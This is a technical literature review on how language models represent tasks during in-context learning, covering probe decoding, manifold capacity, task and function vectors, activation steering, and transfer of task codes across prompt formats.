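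Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared what a probe can decode from a model's representations with what the model answers. They gave eight models technical sketches as lists of shapes and coordinates, and asked how two elements were related, for example parallel, tangent or not constrained. They scored both by macro-F1, which weights the eight possible answers equally and is about 0.125 for guessing. On the same 2,000 pairs per model, probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, but the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Correcting for the models' preferences for certain answers raised the models' scores to 0.142–0.380.

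This gap is partly due to training, since the probes had learned from thousands of labelled pairs and the models from none. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models with LoRA on only 400 labelled pairs, the models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.611–0.627. A little labelled training can therefore greatly improve a model's answers about information that a probe could already read. The parallelism loss may have had a similar effect, since it also uses labels and the base models' hidden states already contained a readable rule.

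Liang and colleagues also tried to change the answers directly by adding the direction that points from the average "no constraint" state to the average "parallel" state. Even at the highest strength, this changed at most 7.0% of answers to "parallel", while random directions of the same length changed up to 8.2%. So a direction that separates two groups well doesn't necessarily control the output. They tested only one pair of relations, though, and other directions might work better.

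### Moving a hidden state along the rule axis

The equivalent experiment in the hidden-rule task would be to move a hidden state along the rule axis, the direction from the mean state under rule 1 to the mean state under rule 2, and see whether the answer changes. If the model uses this axis to choose an answer, the answer for baf should change from left to right, and the answer for zir from right to left. An edit that only pushes the output towards "right" would push both answers that way. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction should have neither effect.

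In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on another task. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of one part of the state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the next state the model wrote followed from the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, versus about 2% for random edits. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new state to compute from, not just a new answer.

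The size of the edit matters too. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In the two settings they studied, these vectors worked at 77 and 26 times the natural difference between the hidden states, but had little effect at natural size. An edit to the rule axis should therefore be no larger than the usual distance between the two rules. If an edit at only one position failed, the model might still be using the axis, because attention could recover the old rule from earlier lines.

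As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment or the regrouping control for the hidden-rule task. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 weights, on groups of three letters, one standing for a cause and two for its effects. The letters came from three alphabets, and for one alphabet, training never included predicting the cause from both effects. The networks still predicted the cause in that case much better than a random baseline, though less accurately than in the cases they had trained on. Changing their internal estimate of the cause shifted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

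*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how large models infer a concept from examples in the prompt. It identifies a subspace in the middle to late layers whose structure persists across contexts. The conference version, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, reports that removing this subspace makes the models considerably worse at the task, and that restoring it in corrupted runs recovers their performance. This is more direct evidence that models use a representation for inference than either of Zeng and Wang's training experiments. But removing a subspace removes both the information and its arrangement, so the result does not show that inference depends on parallel coding directions.

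## How the geometry changes as examples accumulate in the prompt

Zeng and Wang pooled trials from whole blocks, so their scores don't show how a representation develops while a model reads. Other studies have followed hidden states from example to example in simpler tasks whose rule never changes. Several of these studies measure how easily a flat boundary separates the classes.

### Manifold capacity, radius and dimension

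The hidden states of all inputs with the same label form a cloud of points, known in this literature as a class manifold. Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions a linear readout needs to separate these clouds.

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, explain it through random projections. Project all the points onto a randomly chosen space with few dimensions, and ask whether a flat boundary can still separate one class from the others. With very few dimensions it almost never can, and with many it almost always can. If P is the number of classes and D* is the number of dimensions at which success rises most steeply, then

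capacity = P / D*

Five classes with a D* of 50, for example, have a capacity of 0.1.

*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) calculates capacity in an equivalent way. It starts with a random weight vector and finds the smallest correction that puts every point of a class on the correct side of the boundary. Capacity is 1 divided by the average squared length of this correction. For a class with a single point, a random vector is already right half the time and otherwise needs a correction in one direction. The average squared length is therefore 1/2 and the capacity is 2, the same two points per dimension as in Cover's theorem. A class that forms a cloud of points has a lower capacity because the vector has to be right for all of them.

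For a round cloud with many dimensions,

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where D is the cloud's dimension and R is its radius divided by the distance from its centre to the centre of all the data. With R = 2 and D = 60, capacity is 0.021. Reducing D to 40 raises it to 0.031, and also reducing R to 1.5 raises it to 0.036. The values in Xiong and colleagues' experiments are in roughly this range.

Xiong and colleagues calculate radius and dimension from the points that constrain the boundary most. Kirsanov and colleagues use simpler definitions. Their radius is the largest distance between two points of a class, and their dimension is the participation ratio,

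(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the cloud's principal components. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.5.

Capacity concerns one way of dividing the inputs, whereas shattering dimensionality (SD) covers all balanced dichotomies. Capacity, radius and dimension also don't test whether a readout transfers to left-out conditions, as CCGP does. For example, if the eight conditions of the hidden-rule task are tight clouds at random positions, CCGP for the rule is at chance. Capacity for the rule is still at least 0.28, about ten times the values above, because the four rule-1 clouds differ from one another in only three dimensions.

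As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how SD changes with the number of examples in the prompt. Zeng and Wang come closest, plotting decoding accuracy for each of the 35 dichotomies, but they compare sessions with and without inference rather than early and late parts of a prompt.

### Which directions a model can learn to use

Xiong and colleagues studied in-context learning with labels derived from the model's own hidden states. They gave the model each sentence by itself, averaged one layer's hidden states over the sentence, and projected the average onto a chosen axis. The label was 1 if the projection was positive and 0 otherwise. The model then read a prompt of up to 500 labeled sentences and had to predict each label before seeing it. The prompt presented the labels as scores in a neurofeedback experiment, with no description of what they meant.

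Seven of the axes were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the sentence vectors, ranked by decreasing variance. The eighth was fitted to separate the dataset's original labels, which mark whether the behaviour in a sentence is morally acceptable. The main experiment used eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights and took labels from five layers of each. Every sequence also appeared with 0 and 1 swapped, so that a preference for one label could not help.

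All these labels are perfectly separable by a flat boundary in the layer that defines them, but the models learned only some of them. Accuracy rose quickly for the fitted axis and the first few components, but barely improved for components 32, 128 and 512, even after hundreds of examples.

The geometry of the final layer followed the same pattern. For the axes that models learned, capacity rose with the number of examples while radius and dimension fell. For the weak axes, capacity stayed low, and radius and dimension hardly changed or rose slightly. The table shows how each measure correlates with accuracy. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between the class centres with the spread around them.

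| Measure in the final layer | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

These correlations pool all axes and all numbers of examples. Accuracy and capacity both rise for strong axes and both stay low for weak ones, which alone would produce a high correlation. So the correlations don't show that geometry predicts which of two equally long prompts for the same axis will work better. Xiong and colleagues also did not test whether altering the geometry changes accuracy.

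They then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learners that read the same final-layer vectors. The learner that matched best averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. It matched the models' answers better than learners that remember every example or adjust a linear boundary after each one.

A learner of this kind would struggle with weak axes. Suppose the sentence vectors are roughly Gaussian with variance σⱼ² along component j, and the label is the sign of component k. After n examples per class, the class averages differ systematically by about 1.6σₖ along component k. They also differ by chance, with variance 2σⱼ²/n along every other component. The ratio of signal to noise in the learner's decisions is then about

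1.1 × σₖ² × √n / √(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the inverse square of the axis's variance. An axis with a twentieth of the first component's variance needs 400 times as many examples. This would explain why models fail on labels that a well-trained linear probe could read easily.

The failure isn't entirely due to the vectors, because some of the other learners were more accurate than the model when using vectors from the same final layer. But earlier examples had already changed these vectors before the learners used them. The averaging rule may therefore describe only the last step of what the model does.

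Models can sometimes use directions other than those that dominate after training. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* reports that models given sequences generated from a grid or a ring develop hidden states with the same shape, in dimensions other than those that carry the tokens' usual meaning. This result may differ from Xiong and colleagues' because a small graph's nodes recur many times in a prompt, so a model can learn about each one separately. In Xiong and colleagues' task, the model has to classify every sentence from features it shares with others.

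### Examples and instructions

Kirsanov and colleagues compared instructions, which name the task and list the possible categories, with demonstration prompts, which consist of up to 40 sentences with their categories. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Another language model wrote the test sentences so that each had one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents.

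Instructions gave better accuracy than five or fewer examples and worse accuracy than larger sets. Examples increased the capacity of the sentence's own hidden states in the early and middle layers, mostly by reducing the dimension of each class. Instructions had little effect on those states but increased capacity at the last token before the answer.

The change in the sentence's hidden states was about the same whether the examples had correct categories, arbitrary letters, or consistently swapped category names, such as "anger" for joyful sentences. The model was apparently responding more to the kind of sentence in the prompt than to the mapping from sentences to labels. A rise in capacity with more examples therefore does not by itself show that a model is learning the mapping.

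At the last token, even a few examples produced higher capacity but lower accuracy than an instruction. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which sentences Kirsanov and colleagues chose, but capacity barely changed. They conclude that the classes were well separated even in the low-accuracy runs, and that the model's output layer did not use this separation.

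Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if the right category was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Picking one of the five categories at random would give 0.2, so a score below 0.1 suggests that the model often produced something other than a category name. With fewer than five examples, the prompt doesn't contain all the category names.

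The two studies varied different things, so this result need not contradict the 0.83 correlation between capacity and accuracy. Xiong and colleagues compared easy and hard tasks and allowed only two answers. Kirsanov and colleagues held the task and the number of examples fixed and changed only the examples. Capacity seems to limit what a model could answer correctly, while the output layer determines how much of that it does answer correctly.

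The three sets of labels also made it possible to measure how examples of one task affect the capacity for the others. Topic-classification examples raised the capacity for sentiment in the sentence's hidden states, though less than sentiment examples did. At the last token, the topic examples raised the capacity for sentiment in the earlier layers but lowered it in the later ones. Soft prompts, which are input vectors trained directly for one task, reduced the capacity for other tasks even more.

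### Low dimension within a class and high SD

The fall in within-class dimension during in-context learning does not necessarily conflict with the high SD in the monkeys that knew the hidden-rule task. Within-class dimension describes the spread of points that share a label, while SD depends mainly on how the condition means are arranged relative to that spread.

The four conditions on one side of a balanced split differ from one another in at most three dimensions. If a class's dimension falls from 60 to 40 because single trials scatter in fewer directions, these differences can remain. SD may even rise, because the remaining differences are easier to distinguish from the noise.

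The two would conflict only if learning also removed the differences between conditions with the same label. If all four rule-1 conditions ended up at one point and all four rule-2 conditions at another, decoding accuracy would be 1 for the rule, 0.75 for the 16 dichotomies closest to it and 0.5 for the other 18, giving an SD of 0.63. The late layers in Kirsanov and colleagues' study seem to move partway toward this, since capacity falls there for labels the task doesn't need. If the same happens in other tasks, SD should rise in the earlier layers and fall in the later ones as examples accumulate.

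The choice of inputs also matters. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*) found a group of layers with high intrinsic dimension in all five language models they examined. They measured the dimension of hidden states across many texts rather than within a class, so the full set of states can occupy many dimensions while each class becomes more compact.

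When Xu and colleagues enlarged their shared subspace to 2,048 dimensions, restoring it in a corrupted run recovered more of the model's performance, but the added directions were less consistent across contexts. This resembles the trade-off between discriminability and generalizability in the brain.

### Representations that appear just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that a model builds up its representation of a task steadily from one example to the next, but not from one token to the next.

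In task vector experiments, models read lists of questions and answers for tasks such as finding an antonym or naming a country's capital. The task vector is the hidden state at the last colon, just before an answer. Researchers copy it over the hidden state at the same place in a prompt that has a question but no examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector carried the necessary information. Function vectors serve the same purpose but come from the outputs of selected attention heads.

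In 12 of 14 simple tasks, task vectors worked better when they came from prompts with more examples, improving at about the same rate as the model's ordinary accuracy. The two exceptions involved counting colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models counted better with more examples, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks need intermediate steps that don't fit into a single hidden state.

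Token position made a much larger difference. Hidden states at the letters "Q" and "A", at the colon after "Q" and at the line break almost never transferred the task. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained from any of these positions, with almost perfect accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in vocabulary, but it remained high for a group of tasks that use the same words.

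The contrast is less sharp than these results suggest. Li and colleagues inserted each vector at the same kind of token it came from, so a vector from "Q" could affect the answer only through attention from later positions. Moving the vector from the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored the task. Some usable information is therefore present earlier, but at a position where it has little effect on the answer.

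The task vector can also cover only the next part of an answer. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon supported only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, but inserting those vectors alone did not fully restore performance.

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar timing when models work through a logical problem step by step. The capacity for an intermediate result rises sharply when the model computes it, drops almost to its starting level, and rises again when the model needs the result. Only a few results are separable at any time, which keeps the number of dimensions small. A model could therefore make every distinction a task requires and still have a low SD at each token.

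### Known tasks

A model can infer a task from examples either by recognizing one from training or by working out a new one. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small networks in which they could distinguish the two.

In their simplest experiment, each training sequence consists of rolls of one of several biased dice, and the network has to predict the next roll. It never sees which die is in use. With three dice, Yan and colleagues define the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state after many rolls of die k, minus the average over all dice. The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle. After any number of rolls, the hidden state h is approximately

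h ≈ m + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + v

where m is the overall average, v depends only on the latest roll, and the βs are positive and add up to 1. The βs closely track the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the three dice. At first the hidden state is near the middle of the triangle, and it moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

This representation is factorized because the difference between two dice is the same vector whatever the latest roll was. Its parallelism score would therefore be close to 1. Yan and colleagues also found that the interaction between task and token accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation between task-token combinations in any layer for dice. In a second experiment, they used sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. The interaction then accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the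 first three layers, but 42% and 51% in the last two.

The difference between the experiments makes sense because the next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one, so the network never has to combine the two variables. With Markov chains, it has to combine the chain with the current symbol to predict the next one. Bernardi and colleagues proposed the same explanation for why the rule stopped being abstract in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex once the image appeared.

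To test whether the network uses the triangle, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the triangle's plane with a random mixture of the task vectors. The network's predictions moved towards those implied by the new mixture, and the divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Mixtures with the corners swapped or rotated within the same plane did not have this effect, so the positions of the corners matter as well as the plane.

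Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a two-layer network computes such a task vector for Markov chains. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and attention in the second layer averages these codes over the whole sequence:

task vector = (1/n) × [λ(s₀, s₁) + λ(s₁, s₂) + … + λ(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)]

Here λ is a nonlinear code for a pair of symbols. The last part of the network combines this average with the current symbol to predict the next one. During training, the task vectors of different chains gradually formed separate clusters. When Gibson and colleagues gave the network a sequence from one chain but inserted the task vector of another, its predictions followed the inserted vector's chain.

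### New tasks

A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, but the triangle spans only two dimensions. A network that accurately predicts the rolls of any new die must therefore represent it partly outside the plane of the task vectors.

Yan and colleagues trained networks on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. With few rare tasks, the networks treated a new task as a mixture of familiar ones. With many, they estimated the probabilities from the sequence, and the hidden states for new tasks became almost perpendicular to the plane of the three common tasks. The near-perpendicular angle alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

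Removing parts of the hidden state gave stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues searched for a small subspace outside the plane whose removal harmed predictions on rare tasks, then tested it on new ones. The table shows the percentage of the benefit of context that was lost. Values above 100% mean that predictions were worse than with no context.

| Experiment | Plane of task vectors removed: common / new tasks | Other subspace removed: common / new tasks |
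|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions outside the plane reduced performance by at most 3%, so the networks use two largely separate parts of the hidden state. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because for the other subspace the edit reversed the component instead of setting it to zero.

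In Gibson and colleagues' networks, an induction head handles new chains by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaging the symbols that followed them. It therefore retrieves only the statistics needed for the next prediction, without first summarizing the whole chain.

The mechanism a network ended up with depended on the number of chains in its training data. With fewer than about 94 chains, it learned to recognize them. With more, it first developed an induction head, but eventually memorized the chains anyway if there were fewer than about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two mechanisms. When they made the induction head learn more slowly, the threshold roughly doubled. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, but Yan and colleagues found that wider networks only delayed the change and that the amount of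 data per task mattered more.

The evidence from large language models is only observational. Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models on familiar tasks, such as translating a word into French, and on versions with an unnatural change to the question or answer. As examples accumulated, the hidden state approached the corresponding task vector for familiar tasks. For altered tasks, it stayed nearly perpendicular to the familiar task vectors in all but one model. In another test, a Llama model was given statements by one of three fictional people. The weight on the correct person rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

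A task vector and a few recent symbols do not always account for a network's hidden state. Yan and colleagues trained a network on sequences with hidden strings of matching brackets, where the next bracket can depend on one from much earlier. Its hidden state encoded the whole string of brackets so far, and no combination of a task vector and a few recent symbols could account for it.

The hidden-rule task differs from all these experiments because its rule keeps changing. A plain average over 300 lines would shift by only 1/300 after the first line that contradicts the old rule. After several switches, it would settle about halfway between the two rules. A model that infers the new rule from one error must either give recent lines much more weight or represent the alternation itself. Zeng and Wang found that attention is concentrated on the most recent trials, which fits the first possibility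 but doesn't rule out the second.

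## Do task representations carry over to new inputs and formats?

CCGP tests whether a readout of the rule works for words left out of its training, but every trial in the hidden-rule task has the same one-line format. Most tasks can be written in more than one format. For example, a list of word pairs such as "hot, cold" and a multiple-choice question about the opposite of "big" require the same relation between words. To test whether a model represents that relation the same way in both formats, researchers take a vector from one kind of prompt and insert it into the other.

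### How a function vector works

Attention in a language model consists of many heads, each of which adds its own vector to the hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry much of the information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For antonyms, they extracted this information as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites and a new word. For every head, average the output at the last token.
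2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer show a relation. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Average this rise over all tasks to get the head's causal effect, and select the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these were 10 of 448 heads.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

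They added the vector to the hidden state at the last token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-French translation. It counts only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
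| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it. On 20 other prompt templates without examples, the vectors raised average accuracy on the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0%, but accuracy varied considerably between templates.

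These results suggested that a function vector represents the task independently of the prompt it came from. But a vector can work in a new prompt and still contain a lot of information about the old one.

### Selecting heads by effect or by consistency

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such information in four models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They used seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each concept in each format, or 1,050 in total.

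They ranked the heads once by causal effect, averaged over all three formats, and once by consistency across formats. To measure consistency, they calculated the cosine between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then computed the rank correlation between these cosines and a table that has a 1 for two prompts with the same concept and a 0 for any other pair. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Summing the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects gives a function vector, and summing those of the most consistent heads gives what they call a concept vector.

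The two rankings shared at most one head in the top 10 and at most four in the top 20. They are still related, though. In the top 100, they shared 6 to 39 heads depending on the model, about three to seven times the number expected by chance.

In the larger Llama model, the function vectors grouped by question type. Vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. This held even when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter. The concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, partly because their attention heads were chosen for this property.

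### Nearly orthogonal vectors can share a concept code

Opiełka and colleagues argue from the near-orthogonality that the function-vector heads contain no linearly accessible concept code that works across formats. The cosines alone do not show this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of one part for the question type and one for the concept, all perpendicular to one another, and the concept part is identical in both question types. If the question-type part accounts for 90% of the squared length, the cosines are:

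| Two function vectors with | Cosine |
|---|---|
| the same question type, different concepts | 0.90 |
| different question types, the same concept | 0.10 |
| different question types and different concepts | 0 |

These values resemble the reported ones, even though changing "antonym" to "synonym" shifts the vector in exactly the same way for both question types. PS for the concept is therefore 1, and with little noise, a classifier trained on open-ended questions would also work on multiple-choice ones. The question-type part dominates the cosine between whole vectors, but it cancels out in PS, which compares differences between conditions.

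RSA has the same weakness, since a head that strongly encodes question type gets a lower score even if it encodes the concept in a perfectly consistent way across question types. Similarly, a measure of clustering would have missed the abstract rule in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Measuring CCGP for the concept, by training a decoder on all but one question type and testing it on the one left out, would show whether the function vectors encode the concept in the same way across question types.

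Moving the output of a single attention head between formats suggests that some usable information carries over. When Opiełka and colleagues took a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open-ended English prompts with disrupted examples, the probability of the correct answer rose by up to 0.23. From French to English, it rose by up to 0.41. From open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, it rose by at most 0.02, perhaps because the model also has to compare the options in a multiple-choice prompt. The five heads with the largest effects always included some of the top function-vector heads but none of the top concept-vector heads.

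Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, also found that cosines between vectors predict transfer poorly. The experiment covered 12 tasks, six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1, accuracy on antonyms was 0.738 when the vector came from the same template and 0.744 when it came from another. The largest drop was for English-Spanish translation, from 0.833 to 0.656. After controlling for task, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

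But this was an easier test than going from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. All of Nadaf's templates name the task, so a vector only has to strengthen something the prompt already contains. The accuracies are also the highest from trying many layers and vector strengths.

### Steering within and across formats

Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on prompts with competing tasks. A prompt contained three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, then two English-French translations and a new word. Models usually translated the word. The researchers wanted them to apply the first concept instead and answer in English.

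For "salty", the larger Llama model originally assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the continuation whose probability each antonym vector raised most, with the increase in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | beginning of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
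| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice prompts, where answers look like "(d)". Across concepts and models, function vectors taken from prompts in the same format as the test prompt usually had larger effects than concept vectors. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats.

The language part of a function vector seems fairly general. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that a vector for translating English into one language also improved the rank of correct translations into others.

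Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to amplify a concept that is already in the prompt, and the prompt then determines the form of the answer. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts led the model to produce Spanish antonyms.

Opiełka and colleagues multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15 before adding them. Such large edits show what a model can respond to, which may differ from what it normally uses. The same caveat applies to the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

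### Why causal effect and invariance can come apart

If a head directly determines the next token, its output has to depend on the format. For the opposite of "hot", the right next token might be "cold", the French "froid" or the letter of an option. An output that is the same in all three cases cannot select among them, so it can only help if a later step combines it with information about the format. Similarly, an abstract rule code cannot select the word in the hidden-rule task unless a later step combines it with other information.

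Measuring causal effect by replacing one head at a time can miss heads that affect the answer only together. A consistent head may also not affect the answer at all. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads may belong to a backup mechanism that normally has little effect.

A high CCGP may not reflect the mechanism behind a model's answers. Suppose one head adds an abstract rule code that no later step uses, while another adds a word-specific code that determines the answer. CCGP for the rule can be high because of the first head, and removing that head's output would lower CCGP without changing any answers. Removing the second head's output would change the answers but might leave CCGP high.

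Zeng and Wang's CCGP for the rule could come from either kind of head. Measuring each head's CCGP and causal effect would show whether the heads that encode the rule abstractly also influence the choice between left and right.

Sometimes a representation is both invariant and causally important. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a model that has to continue patterns in which one token repeats. Three heads in its first layer replace each token with a code for its role, A or B, according to which other tokens it matches. The study found these heads by their causal effect, and RSA then showed that their output represents the role rather than the particular token. Later steps presumably need the role to complete the pattern, so the invariant code is directly useful.

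### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also describe the task instead of giving examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In their four main Llama models, only 4 to 7 of the top 20 attention heads were the same for instructions and examples. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from making a larger change to the model's activations.

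Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap in another set of heads. They converted each head's output into token scores, the same way a model converts its final hidden state. For a prompt about capital cities, one head's highest-scoring tokens included "cities" and "towns". They call a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens describes the task. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

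They then inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that do not specify a task, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work.

The strength of these heads may also explain some wrong answers. One prompt paired "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6", a missile, with "North Korea", and the query was "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. The intended answer was the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Such ambiguous examples weakened the lexical task heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country". On other prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, amplifying the heads for the intended task corrected some of the answers.

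Lexical task heads are thus both shared and causal, which seems to conflict with *Causality ≠ Invariance*. Differences between the tests may explain this. Yang and colleagues changed a whole group of heads at once and could increase their strength. Both of their prompt styles require the answer itself, whereas the function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues differed most between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Selecting heads by task words also favours those with similar outputs across Yang and colleagues' two prompt styles.

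### Hidden intermediate steps and continuous parameters

Some tasks depend on a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is Ottawa. The model could solve this by first identifying the country. The question could also be a university or landmark, and the answer could be a calling code.

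If some attention heads represent the country independently of the question and answer types, their outputs should also work in prompts with different types. To test this, Hong and colleagues took head outputs from prompts that went from universities to calling codes and inserted them into prompts that went from cities to capitals. With 20 examples per prompt, changing two heads in one layer often made the model name the capital of the country in the university prompt. Before the change, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among possible next tokens. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten in at least 73% of cases and first in more than 40%.

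Heads in later layers represented the type of answer. Their outputs were similar for capital-city puzzles and for prompts with randomly shuffled capitals, which have the right type of answer but no puzzle to solve. The model therefore seems to identify the country first and then combine it with the answer type.

Here, too, the code can exist before it has much effect. With only two examples, the two country heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but after the same intervention, the new capital ranked around 1,000th or lower in about 30% of cases. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model has not yet inferred that it should use this mechanism. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a weaker version of the mechanism and was much less accurate.

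Hong and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on tasks with a numerical parameter. In one task, the network had to infer a number k from a few examples and add it to a new number. For each k, they averaged the second layer's attention output, and these averages lay almost exactly on a line, in order of k.

Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest k made the network add a number in between. If those values of k are 1 and 10, for instance, two-thirds of the first vector plus one-third of the second should make the network add 4. The intended answer was almost always among the network's top three. But if 4 was also one of the training values, this shows only that the representations of known tasks are in order, not that the network can perform a new task.

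In the other task, the network predicted the next point on a circle around the origin. The vectors for 24 evenly spaced radii lay close to a smooth curve, also in order of radius, and two dimensions captured 94% to 97% of their variance. The training radii were random, so they almost certainly did not include these exact values. However, a single point reveals the radius, so this task requires less inference than the hidden-rule task.

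### Negation and explicit concepts

Function vectors work less well for some tasks that depend on sentence structure. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word ("not"), and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects ("call customer service often").

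When the prompt contained no examples, vectors for finding the negation word recovered up to 90% of the answers that GPT-J got right with ten examples, and up to 80% of Qwen3's. Vectors for finding the scope of the negation recovered between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the method and the output format. This may be partly because most scope answers are several words long, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when it only had to give the last word of the scope.

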